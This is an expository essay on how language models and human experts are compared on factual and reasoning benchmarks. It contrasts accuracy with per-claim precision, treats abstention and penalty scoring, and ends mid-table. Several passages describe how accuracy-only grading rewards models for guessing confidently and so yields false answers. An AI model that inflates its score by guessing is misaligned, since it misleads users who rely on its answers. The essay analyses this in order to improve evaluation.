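# Breadth of knowledge and per-claim reliability in comparisons of language models with people

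## Knowing many facts and rarely stating false ones

There are two ways to be good at answering factual questions. Breadth means knowing the right answer to many questions, and reliability means that the answers given are true. The two often go together, since people who know a subject well tend to make fewer mistakes in it. But it is possible to have one without the other, which matters when comparing a person with a language model (a program that learns from very large collections of text and produces text in reply to a prompt).

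Suppose an examiner asks a marine biologist and a language model the same 100 questions on many subjects. The biologist answers 30, mostly about animals and oceans, and gets 29 right. She says "I don't know" to the other 70. The model answers all 100 and gets 60 right. The usual marking counts only correct answers, so the model scores about twice as high. But 2 in 5 of the model's answers are false, compared with 1 in 30 of the biologist's. Real results can follow the same pattern.

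### Three outcomes and the measures they give

A question with a single right answer can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, where the person or program declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article from the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the same three categories. Four measures follow from counting them:

- Accuracy is correct answers as a share of all questions asked, whether or not an answer was attempted.
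- Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, right or wrong.
- Precision, or per-claim reliability, is correct answers as a share of the answers given.
- Error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions asked.

An essay or a long chatbot reply does not answer a fixed list of questions, so accuracy and coverage have no obvious definition for it. Precision can still be measured as the fraction of its claims that are true.

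The table gives all four measures for the invented exam and for two models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Coverage | Precision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist (invented) | 29 | 1 | 70 | 29% | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Model (invented) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
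| gpt-5-thinking-mini (2025) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22% | 48% | 46% | 26% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24% | 99% | 24% | 75% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It answered about twice as many questions, and per 100 questions it got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. The two models may well know different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. Still, OpenAI attributes the pattern to guessing, and it is hard to see what else would produce so many extra errors and so few extra correct answers.

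The measures are linked by a simple identity:

accuracy = coverage × precision

Accuracy is coverage times precision, or (answers given ÷ questions asked) × (correct answers ÷ answers given), and the number of answers given cancels. For the biologist, 0.30 × 0.967 = 0.29. Readers therefore can't infer much about precision from accuracy alone. If accuracy is 24%, precision can range from 24%, if the system answers every question, to 100%, if it answers only the questions it gets right. One more number is usually enough to calculate precision. Coverage is accuracy plus error rate, so a reader who knows accuracy and either the error rate or the share of abstentions can work out the rest.

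Error rate and precision are also easy to confuse. An error rate of 26%, as gpt-5-thinking-mini had, may sound as if about three answers in four were right. In fact more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, because the 26 errors sit among only 48 answers. The error rate tells an examiner how often a question led to a false statement, while a user who already has an answer in hand needs the precision. (The term "hallucination rate" adds to the confusion, as OpenAI uses it for the error rate and at least one benchmark uses it for a different fraction.)

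Calibration, the last of the basic terms, cannot be calculated from the three counts alone. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. For example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct, and the same should hold at other confidence levels. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say that it does not know, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. If o4-mini had attached a confidence of 24% to every SimpleQA answer, its calibration would have been excellent, but its answers would have been no better. The uniform 24% also would not have helped anyone decide which answers to discard, because that requires higher confidence on the right answers than on the wrong ones.

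### Silence, and how TruthfulQA dealt with it

A system that declines every question makes no false claims. Its error rate is zero, and its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). If it then answers one easy question correctly, its precision is 100%. Because a system can achieve high precision by answering very few questions, precision needs to be reported with coverage or accuracy.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether language models tell the truth. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories, targeting false beliefs that some people hold and that a model might repeat by imitating human text. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, which meant that a model that answered "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful. So they also scored whether each answer was informative,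 and reported the share of answers that were both. They describe truthfulness and informativeness as loosely analogous to precision and recall (recall is the share of the available right answers that a system finds).

The marking scheme included a separate score for informativeness because an answer can be true without telling the reader anything. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model could reply "You smash a mirror" and receive full marks for truth and none for informativeness. A false answer did not count as an abstention just because it was hedged. The reply "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%" to a question about how much of the brain people use scored only 0.2 out of 1 for truth.

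The two scores differed greatly. The best performer was GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, given a "helpful" prompt with instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

| Share of answers | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

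With the helpful prompt, GPT-3's share of true answers rose by almost 38 points, but its share of true and informative answers rose by only about 3. Most of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer, which was still useful because false answers fell from about 80% to 42%. If we count "informative" answers as attempts to answer, GPT-3's precision rose from 19% to 34%, a real gain but much smaller than the rise in true answers suggests. This count is rough, because "I have no comment" got full marks for informativeness on questions nobody could answer, such as who won an election that has not yet happened. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model, matched the best GPT-3 result on truth but gave well under half as many true and informative answers.

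Lin and colleagues compare these scores with a human baseline of 94% true answers, and 87% both true and informative. The baseline comes from one outside researcher, who answered 250 randomly chosen questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false, and suspected that about a third of those reflected disagreement with their marking and the rest were slips made in haste. The baseline therefore does not show what people in general know from memory. The general public might do a good deal worse on these questions, which were chosen because some people get them wrong.

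The comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage in two other ways. It had no internet access, and 437 of the 817 questions were those left after Lin and colleagues discarded ones that GPT-3 consistently got right. The lack of internet access alone does not seem to explain the gap. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, did better than the original but still fell well short of the human participant, especially in giving answers that were both true and informative.

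In 2021, the larger models in a family were generally less truthful, because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. By January 2025, when *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* appeared, the most capable models often scored highest. The strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to a human baseline, although nobody had measured one for the new format. In that format, the model has to choose between one true and one false answer. Coverage is therefore 100% by design and accuracy equals precision, so a good score does not show whether a model would have declined to answer when it did not know.

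### James's two aims and Goldman's two standards

The philosopher William James distinguished these two goals in an 1896 address, reprinted in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*. He argued that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are two different laws. People take them for one because believing a truth protects them from the opposing falsehood. But rejecting a falsehood hardly ever leads to the truth by itself. Someone who rejects one falsehood may believe another, or may believe nothing at all. A person who believes nothing obeys the second law perfectly but learns no truths by doing so, much like a model that answers "No comment" to every question.

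The English mathematician W. K. Clifford, whom James opposed, held that it is better to suspend belief forever than to believe on insufficient evidence. James replied that this preference expressed a private horror of being duped, which no one is rationally required to share. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

James thought that where nothing forces a decision, one should wait for the evidence and give up the chance of being right early, and he held that scientific questions are almost always like this. He made exceptions for cases where waiting can itself do harm. A court has to decide on the best evidence it can get, and a man who puts off a marriage proposal until he is certain of the outcome loses the marriage as surely as if he had decided against it. James used the argument to defend religious faith,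 but one can reject that defense and still accept the distinction. He was also writing about what people believe, whereas a test records what they say. Still, in both cases the facts alone do not determine how bad an error is compared with a missed truth, and an examiner who deducts points for wrong answers is assigning a number to that comparison.

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Alvin Goldman drew a distinction similar to James's, but applied it to the processes by which people form beliefs, such as perception, memory and inference. The reliability of a process is the proportion of true beliefs among those it produces, which is the same measure as precision. Goldman held that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. According to William Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, Goldman tentatively required more than half of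 the beliefs to be true but did not settle on an exact figure.

The other standard is power, a term Thagard (1997), in *Internet Epistemology*, takes from Goldman. He measures the power of a practice by its ability to help people find true answers to the questions that interest them. A process that produced five beliefs a year, all of them true, would be perfectly reliable but have almost no power. Thagard's example of a powerful practice is the printing press, which gave scholars access to many more books and let them compare one with another. He was writing about social practices, but the idea also applies to individuals. Goldman (1987), in *Foundations of social epistemics*, held that much the same standards apply to both, and Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, lists power among the virtues that Goldman ascribed to individuals.

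Goldman's critics raised difficulties that also apply to test scores. Alston points out that reliability depends on how a process would do over a long and varied run of cases, not just on its track record, since a bad process used only once may happen to give a true result. The biologist's 97% rests on 30 answers, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 93%, so the precision of people who answer few questions is hard to estimate from a single test. Alston also thinks it unreasonable to demand the same reliability for every task. Working out another person's motives is much harder than seeing what is right in front of you, so a success rate that would be poor for eyesight may be respectable for judging motives.

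Hatfield doubts that basic mental processes have a fixed reliability at all. For instance, whether checking new beliefs against old ones leads toward the truth or away from it depends on whether the old beliefs are mostly true. A model's precision similarly depends on the questions as much as on the model. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in their questions, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies, the questions no longer involved a misconception and the largest version of GPT-3 did well.

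Power also depends on the questions, which in Thagard's wording are those that interest the person asking. The biologist scored 29% on a list someone else wrote. She might have answered nearly everything on a list of what she needs to know for her work, with about the same precision.

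## How a model can outscore every expert and still be wrong more often per answer

Most of the questions were outside the biologist's subject, which may be the only reason she scored lower than the model on accuracy. But even in an expert's own field, a model can get more questions right than the expert and still give a larger share of false answers. A larger invented exam makes this easier to see.

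### An exam in ten fields

Suppose an exam has 100 questions in each of ten fields, such as chemistry, law and music. A language model answers all 1,000 and gets 75 right in every field. Ten experts, one from each field, take the same exam and may skip questions. Each expert answers 70 questions in her own field and gets 69 right. In each of the other nine fields, she answers 10 and gets 9 right. She therefore answers 70 + 90 = 160 questions and gets 69 + 81 = 150 right.

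| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all fields | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Model, any one field | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| One expert, all fields | 1,000 | 150 | 10 | 840 | 15% | 93.75% |
| One expert, own field | 100 | 69 | 1 | 30 | 69% | 98.6% |
| One expert, nine other fields | 900 | 81 | 9 | 810 | 9% | 90% |
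| Panel, each expert in own field | 1,000 | 690 | 10 | 300 | 69% | 98.6% |

The model gets more questions right than any expert, even in the expert's own field. But 1 in 4 of the answers it gives is wrong. An expert gets 1 in 16 of her answers wrong overall, 1 in 70 in her own field, and 1 in 10 in fields she barely knows.

The model's accuracy is higher because it answers more questions. In the expert's own field, it gives 30 more answers than she does, getting 6 more right and 24 more wrong. Whether the extra correct answers are worth the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer lost more than a quarter of a point, the expert would score higher in her field.

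This result doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. Suppose that an expert has coverage c and precision p, and that a model which answers everything has accuracy m, which is then also its precision. The model has higher accuracy if m is greater than c × p, and the expert has higher precision if p is greater than m. Both are true whenever

c × p < m < p

In her own field, the expert correctly answers 69% of all the questions, and 98.6% of the answers she gives are right. Any model that answers every question and gets between 69% and 98.6% right will outscore her but be wrong more often per answer. Over the whole exam, the range is 15% to 93.75%. If her precision stays the same, the range widens as she skips more questions.

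The example assumes that experts are good at judging what they know, which is not true in every field. It also assumes that the model answers every question, but a model that is allowed to abstain can raise its precision by withholding its least certain answers.

### One expert, a specialist or a panel

An examiner comparing the model with "human experts" has to choose a row of the table. The model's accuracy is 60 percentage points higher than that of one expert tested on all ten fields, and 6 points higher than that of an expert tested on her own field. It also leads by 6 points against a panel in which each expert answers questions in her own field. That comparison covers all 1,000 questions, of which the panel gets 690 right and 10 wrong, and the model gets 750 right and 250 wrong. The experts know the same things in all three comparisons, and their precision is higher than the model's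 in each.

The most useful comparison depends on who would answer if the model didn't. The comparison with a single expert is more useful to someone whose only alternative is a well-read friend. A large hospital is closer to the panel, except that its staff have to work out which specialist to ask, whereas the exam questions are already sorted by field.

A panel can also pool its answers. In each field, the nine outsiders give 81 right answers between them, but some or all of these may be to questions the specialist also got right. The share of questions that at least one expert gets right could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 100%. The panel would overtake the model on this measure if the outsiders correctly answered at least 7 of the 31 questions in each field that the specialist did not.

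In a 2025 contest on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, whether the model beat people depended on whether the human teams were scored separately or together. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 strong students and subject experts worked in eight teams on 23 of the problems, with internet access and 4.5 hours. The teams solved 19% of these problems on average and 35% between them. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined. Epoch AI considered 19% a bit low because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced areas, and 35% too high because people had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. It estimated the human score on these problems at 20–30%, a range that includes the model's score.

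Models have improved a lot since then. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the hardest tier of a revised FrontierMath. An Epoch AI audit had found errors in 42% of the original problems, so some of the 23 in the contest may have been faulty too.

Another way to pool answers is to vote. In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists answered 600 multiple-choice questions about which feature of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. The chemists averaged 73.3%, and the best of them scored 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored between the two, at 76.7%. But the chemists' most common answer was correct on 99.7% of the questions, 23 points above the model. Voting worked so well because the chemists rarely made the same mistake. On 414 questions, two or three of the eight were wrong, and on 321 of those they picked different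 wrong options.

Voting does not help when experts share an error. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of something to different users and measures which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running such tests judged 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Their high-confidence answers did no better, at 49.3%. Experts like these would have had no advantage in precision in the invented exam.

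### The mix of questions

The composition of the exam matters as much as the choice of people. Let w be the share of questions that come from one expert's own field. On the numbers above, her accuracy and precision are

accuracy = 0.09 + 0.60w

precision = (0.09 + 0.60w) ÷ (0.10 + 0.60w)

In the original exam, w is 0.1, so her accuracy is 15% and her precision is 93.75%. If half the questions came from her field, her accuracy would be 39% and her precision 97.5%. The model would stay at 75% on both. An examiner can therefore set the model's lead on accuracy anywhere between 6 and 66 points by changing only the mix of fields.

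The model always keeps its lead in this example because it is equally good at everything, but real models are uneven. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on factual questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering, and found that models from three different labs led in different domains. Changing the mix of questions could therefore alter how models rank against each other, as well as how they rank against people.

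One of the eight chemists is a real counterpart to the invented expert. He was a faculty member with more than 15 years' experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, and during the test he marked the questions outside his main research area.

| Share correct | Questions | Chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In his area | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his area | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All questions | 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

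The model won overall by 5 points because it did twice as well as the chemist on questions outside his area. About 57% of the questions were in his area. At the same success rates, the two would have tied if that share had been about 64%, and the chemist would have won if it had been higher.

This is only one person, and he decided for himself which questions fell within his expertise. If he tended to mark difficult questions as outside his area, the 94.1% is too high. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the model did worse on the questions he claimed as his own than on the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's competitive overall score reflects its breadth and not a better ability to pick the right explanation.

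Examiners sometimes try to correct for the mix of questions afterward, but the correction can be unreliable. FrontierMath's contest problems differed in difficulty from the full set, so Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full set's difficulty. This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined teams' score from 35% to 52%. But the same method gave o4-mini about 37%, compared with its measured score of 19% on the full set. Epoch AI concluded that the adjustment might not be any good. The easier problems in the contest may have been easier than others with the same difficulty label.

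### Why forced answers make experts look unreliable

Many tests require an answer to every question or give no credit for a blank. All eight chemists answered every question, so their accuracy and precision were equal by design. The chemist who marked which questions were in his area got 170 wrong, 150 of them outside it. If a colleague had asked him one of those 150, he might well have said it was outside his area instead of giving a wrong answer.

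If he had abstained on every question he marked as outside his area, he would have given 340 answers and got 320 right. His accuracy would have fallen from 71.7% to 53.3%, because he would have lost 110 correct answers, but his precision would have risen from 71.7% to 94.1%. His knowledge of chemistry is the same in both cases. A forced-choice baseline counts his guesses as claims, so it doesn't measure how often he would be wrong if he could say "I don't know."

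The effect on the ten-field exam is larger. If each question has four options and the experts must guess blindly where they would have abstained, a quarter of those guesses will be right on average.

| One expert | Free to abstain: accuracy | Free to abstain: precision | Forced to answer: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own field | 69% | 98.6% | 76.5% |
| Nine other fields | 9% | 90% | 31.5% |
| All fields | 15% | 93.75% | 36% |

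When the expert must answer every question in her own field, she beats the model on accuracy by 76.5% to 75%. When she is free to abstain, 1 in 70 of her answers is wrong, compared with 1 in 4 of the model's. Forced choice raises her accuracy but greatly lowers her precision, which makes her and the model look about equally reliable.

Assuming that experts guess blindly is a simplification. They can often rule out an option or two, and their guesses would then be right more than one time in four. An expert may also be sure of a wrong answer, and letting the expert abstain would not remove that error.

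### The GPQA and MMLU baselines

Two of the best-known human baselines come from papers that introduced multiple-choice tests. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GPQA test, whose graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

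| Baseline | Accuracy | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, experts | 65% | People with a PhD, or working toward one, in the question's field | GPQA questions in their own field |
| GPQA, non-experts | 34% | Skilled people from outside the field, with web access | GPQA questions outside their field |
| MMLU, "expert-level" | 89.8% | Nobody; an estimate based on strong exam candidates | Exams that supplied MMLU's questions, with guesses for missing data |
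| MMLU, unspecialized | 34.5% | Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | MMLU |

GPQA's 65% baseline comes from experts answering questions in their own fields, such as physicists answering physics questions. No individual had to know all three sciences, so the baseline resembles the panel in the ten-field exam. The 34% baseline is closer to the score of an expert working outside her field. A model that scores 50% on GPQA therefore does better than a skilled outsider and worse than a group of specialists, and "human level" could refer to either of their scores.

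The accounts of these figures mention no option to abstain. If everyone had to choose one of four options, some of the 65% came from luck. Suppose the experts knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest blindly:

0.65 = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

This gives k = 53%. Out of 100 questions, the experts would have known 53 and guessed 47, with about 12 of the guesses right and 35 wrong. If they had been allowed to abstain, they might have answered only the 53 they knew and made no errors, but that surely overestimates them. Rein and colleagues also report an adjusted accuracy of 74%, which discounts mistakes that the experts recognized afterward. Those mistakes look more like slips than guesses, and someone who makes a slip usually thinks the answer is right. The experts' precision when free to abstain was probably somewhere between 65% and 100%, but we can't narrow that range using the published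 accuracy alone.

Other sources give different baselines for the same test. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, and reported that its model o1 had beaten them. The text gives neither the experts' score nor how many took part, but a news report reposted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* put their score at just under 70%. OpenAI later cited an "expert baseline of 70%" for GPQA without saying who the experts were. A description of GPQA Diamond on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the original 65% and 34% as scores on the 198-question subset, although Rein and colleagues reported them for GPQA more broadly.

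These differences mattered when models were close to the baseline. In 2024 o1 got 77% on a single attempt at each question, only a few points above the adjusted figure of 74%. It scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry, so its lead over the experts depended on how many physics questions the test contained.

By 2026 the best models had passed every version of the human figure for accuracy. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45% on September 1, 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. A model that answers everything and gets 95% right is still wrong in about 1 answer in 20, and the human baselines do not show whether specialists who could abstain would have a higher or lower error rate.

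MMLU's 89.8% needs even more care because it is an estimate that combines the accuracy of a different top candidate in each subject. No group of experts took the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile accuracy on the exams that supplied MMLU's questions, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they didn't have that information, they made an educated guess.

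A top exam candidate is also not quite the same as an experienced practitioner. Some of MMLU's questions are at elementary or high-school level, and "expert" is a poor description of the people who take exams at those levels. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether candidates could leave questions blank. But on an exam that counts only correct answers, a blank scores the same as an error, so candidates have good reason to guess.

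In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 9 points above the crowd workers and 46 points below the estimate for experts, so it could fairly be described as either better or far worse than people. Hendrycks and colleagues remarked that it was unusually broad but had not mastered any one subject, and suspected that people have the opposite profile. By September 2024, OpenAI was reporting scores above 90% for its o1 models, higher than the expert estimate. That is impressive breadth, since no individual is likely to be a top candidate in all 57 subjects. But the o1 models only beat an estimate of expert accuracy, and MMLU has no baseline for how often experts are wrong when they choose to answer.

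### Reporting who the humans were

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce or use language-model benchmarks, 146 entries included one and 305 did not. Where a baseline exists, the people tested may have been chosen because they were easy to recruit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives graduate students and collaborators as examples, and argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on both the benchmark and the sample of people. It proposes comparing models with the whole distribution of human performance instead of a single average for "people" or "experts."

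*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out what developers should disclose when they report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For a human baseline, they should describe the participants, explain how they recruited them and elicited their answers, give statistics on their performance, and explain how the human test differed from the AI test. Without these details, an "expert" baseline is hard to interpret, as the various GPQA figures show.

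The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting with human pathogens on which a score of 31% exceeds the median for expert biologists. Each biologist answered only a subset of questions tailored to their expertise, so a model that takes the complete test is not being compared with them on identical questions. The biologists' median shows how specialists do in their own areas, but it is weak evidence of how one biologist would do on the whole test.

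*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points to work on testing people and models under the same conditions, since differences in how a task is administered can hide what either side can do. One such condition is whether test-takers may abstain. Jackson and colleagues, for example, told models to answer only if confident, so it would be unfair to compare the models' precision on that test with that of people who had to answer every question. The summary checklist by McCaslin and colleagues has no separate item for abstention, though it would fit under how developers elicited the human answers. If developers also published the numbers of right, wrong and blank answers for both sides, readers could calculate accuracy and precision.

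## Scoring with penalties for wrong answers

When one side has more right answers and also more wrong ones, counts of right, wrong and blank answers are not enough to determine who did better. Examiners have long dealt with this by deducting points for errors. The size of the deduction determines when a test-taker should answer and can determine who scores higher.

### When an answer is worth giving

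Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A test-taker whose answer has probability p of being right gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. The expected score is

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better on average when p(1 + L) is greater than L, or

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

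The right-hand side is the answer threshold, t. Solving for L gives L = t ÷ (1 − t). An examiner who wants answers only from people who are more than 90% likely to be right should therefore deduct 9 points for an error.

| Penalty (L) | Answer threshold (t) | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Expected score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
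| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the expected score of an answer is p, the probability that it is correct. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this for any question that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." The test-taker knows that one of a finite number of possible answers is correct, so at least one of them must have a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. This holds however unsure the test-taker is, and it applies to every test that reports only accuracy.

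An examiner can create the same incentives without deductions by giving t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. Answering then earns p points on average, so it is the better choice when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t converts marks of 1, t and 0 into 1, 0 and −L. For example, the biologist who got 29 questions right and 1 wrong and left 70 blank scores 29 − 3 = 26 with a penalty of 3. If each blank earns 0.75 instead, she scores 29 + 52.5 = 81.5, which converts to (81.5 − 75) ÷ 0.25 = 26. Kalai and colleagues used rewards in their own experiments because the instruction is easier to understand. If a blank earns 75% of a point, a test-taker should answer when more than 75% likely to be right.

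### The break-even penalty

A test-taker with accuracy a and error rate e scores a − L × e per question. Two test-takers score the same when

a₁ − L × e₁ = a₂ − L × e₂

which gives

L = (a₁ − a₂) ÷ (e₁ − e₂)

The break-even penalty is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in error rate. Below it, the side with more right answers wins, and above it the side with fewer wrong ones does. (If one side has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it wins at every penalty and there is nothing to calculate.)

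In the ten-field exam, the model's error rate was 24 points higher than the experts'. The model was 60 points more accurate than one expert tested on all ten fields, so the break-even penalty is 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5. It was 6 points more accurate than an expert in her own field, or than the panel of specialists, which gives a break-even penalty of 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25.

| Score per 100 questions | L = 0 | L = 0.25 | L = 1 | L = 2.5 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
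|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 75 | 68.75 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | −150 |
| One expert, all fields | 15 | 14.75 | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Expert in own field, or panel | 69 | 68.75 | 68 | 66.5 | 66 | 60 |

The model outscores a lone generalist even if the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the credit for a correct one, but the specialists outscore the model once the penalty exceeds a quarter of that credit.

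At the break-even penalty, the answer threshold equals the share of the model's extra answers that are right. In the specialist's field, 6 of the model's 30 extra answers are right, or 20%, which is the threshold for a penalty of 0.25. Compared with the generalist, the model gives 84 extra answers per 100 questions, and 60 of them are right. That is about 71%, the threshold for a penalty of 2.5. In both comparisons, the model outscores the person when the share of its extra answers that are right is above the threshold.

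At a penalty of 3, the model scores zero, the same as someone who hands in a blank paper. Any test-taker scores zero when the penalty L equals the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, or precision ÷ (1 − precision). For the specialist, that penalty is 69.

In practice, break-even penalties can be very small. On OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, o4-mini's lead over gpt-5-thinking-mini disappears once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points (2 ÷ 49). In a separate run, Kalai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 20.6% and an error rate of 76.8% for o4-mini, against 16.0% and 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. The break-even penalty there is 4.6 ÷ 56.0, or about 0.08. At a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score −56 and GPT-5-mini −5, both below the zero they would get for answering nothing.

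These calculations hold each side's answers fixed. A model that still answers everything when L is 9 could score more by withholding its weakest answers, if it could tell which they were. The specialist could also score more when there is no penalty, by guessing on the 30 questions she leaves blank.

### Formula scoring and the correction for guessing

In exams for people, the usual penalty has a different purpose. It cancels the points that students would otherwise get by luck on multiple-choice questions. If a question has n options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/n, and its expected score is

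1/n − L × (n − 1)/n

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, random guessing among n options scores zero on average when L = 1 ÷ (n − 1). Testing specialists call this method formula scoring, while number-right scoring counts only correct answers. In the Dutch medical test that Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017) studied in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, questions had two to five options, and the penalty ranged from 1 point for two options to a quarter of a point for five.

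| Options (n) | Penalty (L) | Answer threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |

If students either know an answer or guess blindly, the formula score also estimates how much they know. For GPQA's experts, 65 − 35 ÷ 3 gives the same 53% as before.

With n options, the threshold for guessing is always a 1/n chance of being right, so the penalty cancels only the expected gain from blind guessing. A student who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly from the rest. Her expected score is 1/3 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 1/9, so she should guess, even though she will be wrong two times out of three. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) also note in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* that the typical penalty deters random guessing but not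 guessing by students with partial knowledge.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, and a blind guess at a date or a name is almost never right. The correction for lucky guesses, 1 ÷ (n − 1) for n options, shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it would deduct almost nothing on these questions. Some tests of language models use penalties of 1 or more, and the justification for these has to be that false answers do harm.

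### What students do with a "don't know" option

The calculations so far assume that test-takers want the highest expected score and know their chances of being right, but people may do neither. Suppose two students each know the answers to 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and have a hunch about the other 50 that is right 70% of the time. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. The first student answers everything, gets 85 right and 15 wrong, and scores 70. The second answers only the questions she is sure of and scores 50. They know the same things, so the 20-point gap comes from their different willingness to guess.

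The second student's caution makes little sense in a long exam. If her hunches are independent, answering all 50 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lowering her score. With a penalty of 3, however, caution would be the better strategy, and she would win by 50 points to 40.

Medical progress tests provide much of the evidence on whether real students behave like this. A progress test covers what students should know at the end of their training, and students in every year take it at regular intervals, so nobody expects beginners to know most of the answers. *The progress test of medicine* (Tio, Schutte and colleagues, 2016) describes the Dutch version, which more than 10,000 students took four times a year. Each test had 200 questions with a question-mark option that scored zero. The schools kept the option because they wanted students to learn that they cannot know everything. When students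 who did not know an answer also had to mark the likeliest option, they got more questions right than under formula scoring. Tio and colleagues take this as a sign of partial knowledge, although blind guesses alone would have produced some increase.

Dutch schools later replaced this test with an adaptive one, in which a computer chooses questions to suit the student's level and there is no question mark option. In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) used this change to compare how the same students did with and without the option. They followed 5,914 students at seven medical schools who had taken at least two of four old tests from 2021 and 2022 and at least three of five adaptive tests from May 2022 to May 2023. They expressed each result in standard deviations from the average for students at the same stage. They then asked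 whether, among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions blank did better or worse on the new one.

| Year of study | Students | Change in adaptive score per standard deviation of extra blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,067 | +0.47 |
| 2 | 1,017 | +0.39 |
| 3 | 415 | +0.32 |
| 4 | 2,615 | +0.24 |
| 5 | 800 | +0.22 |

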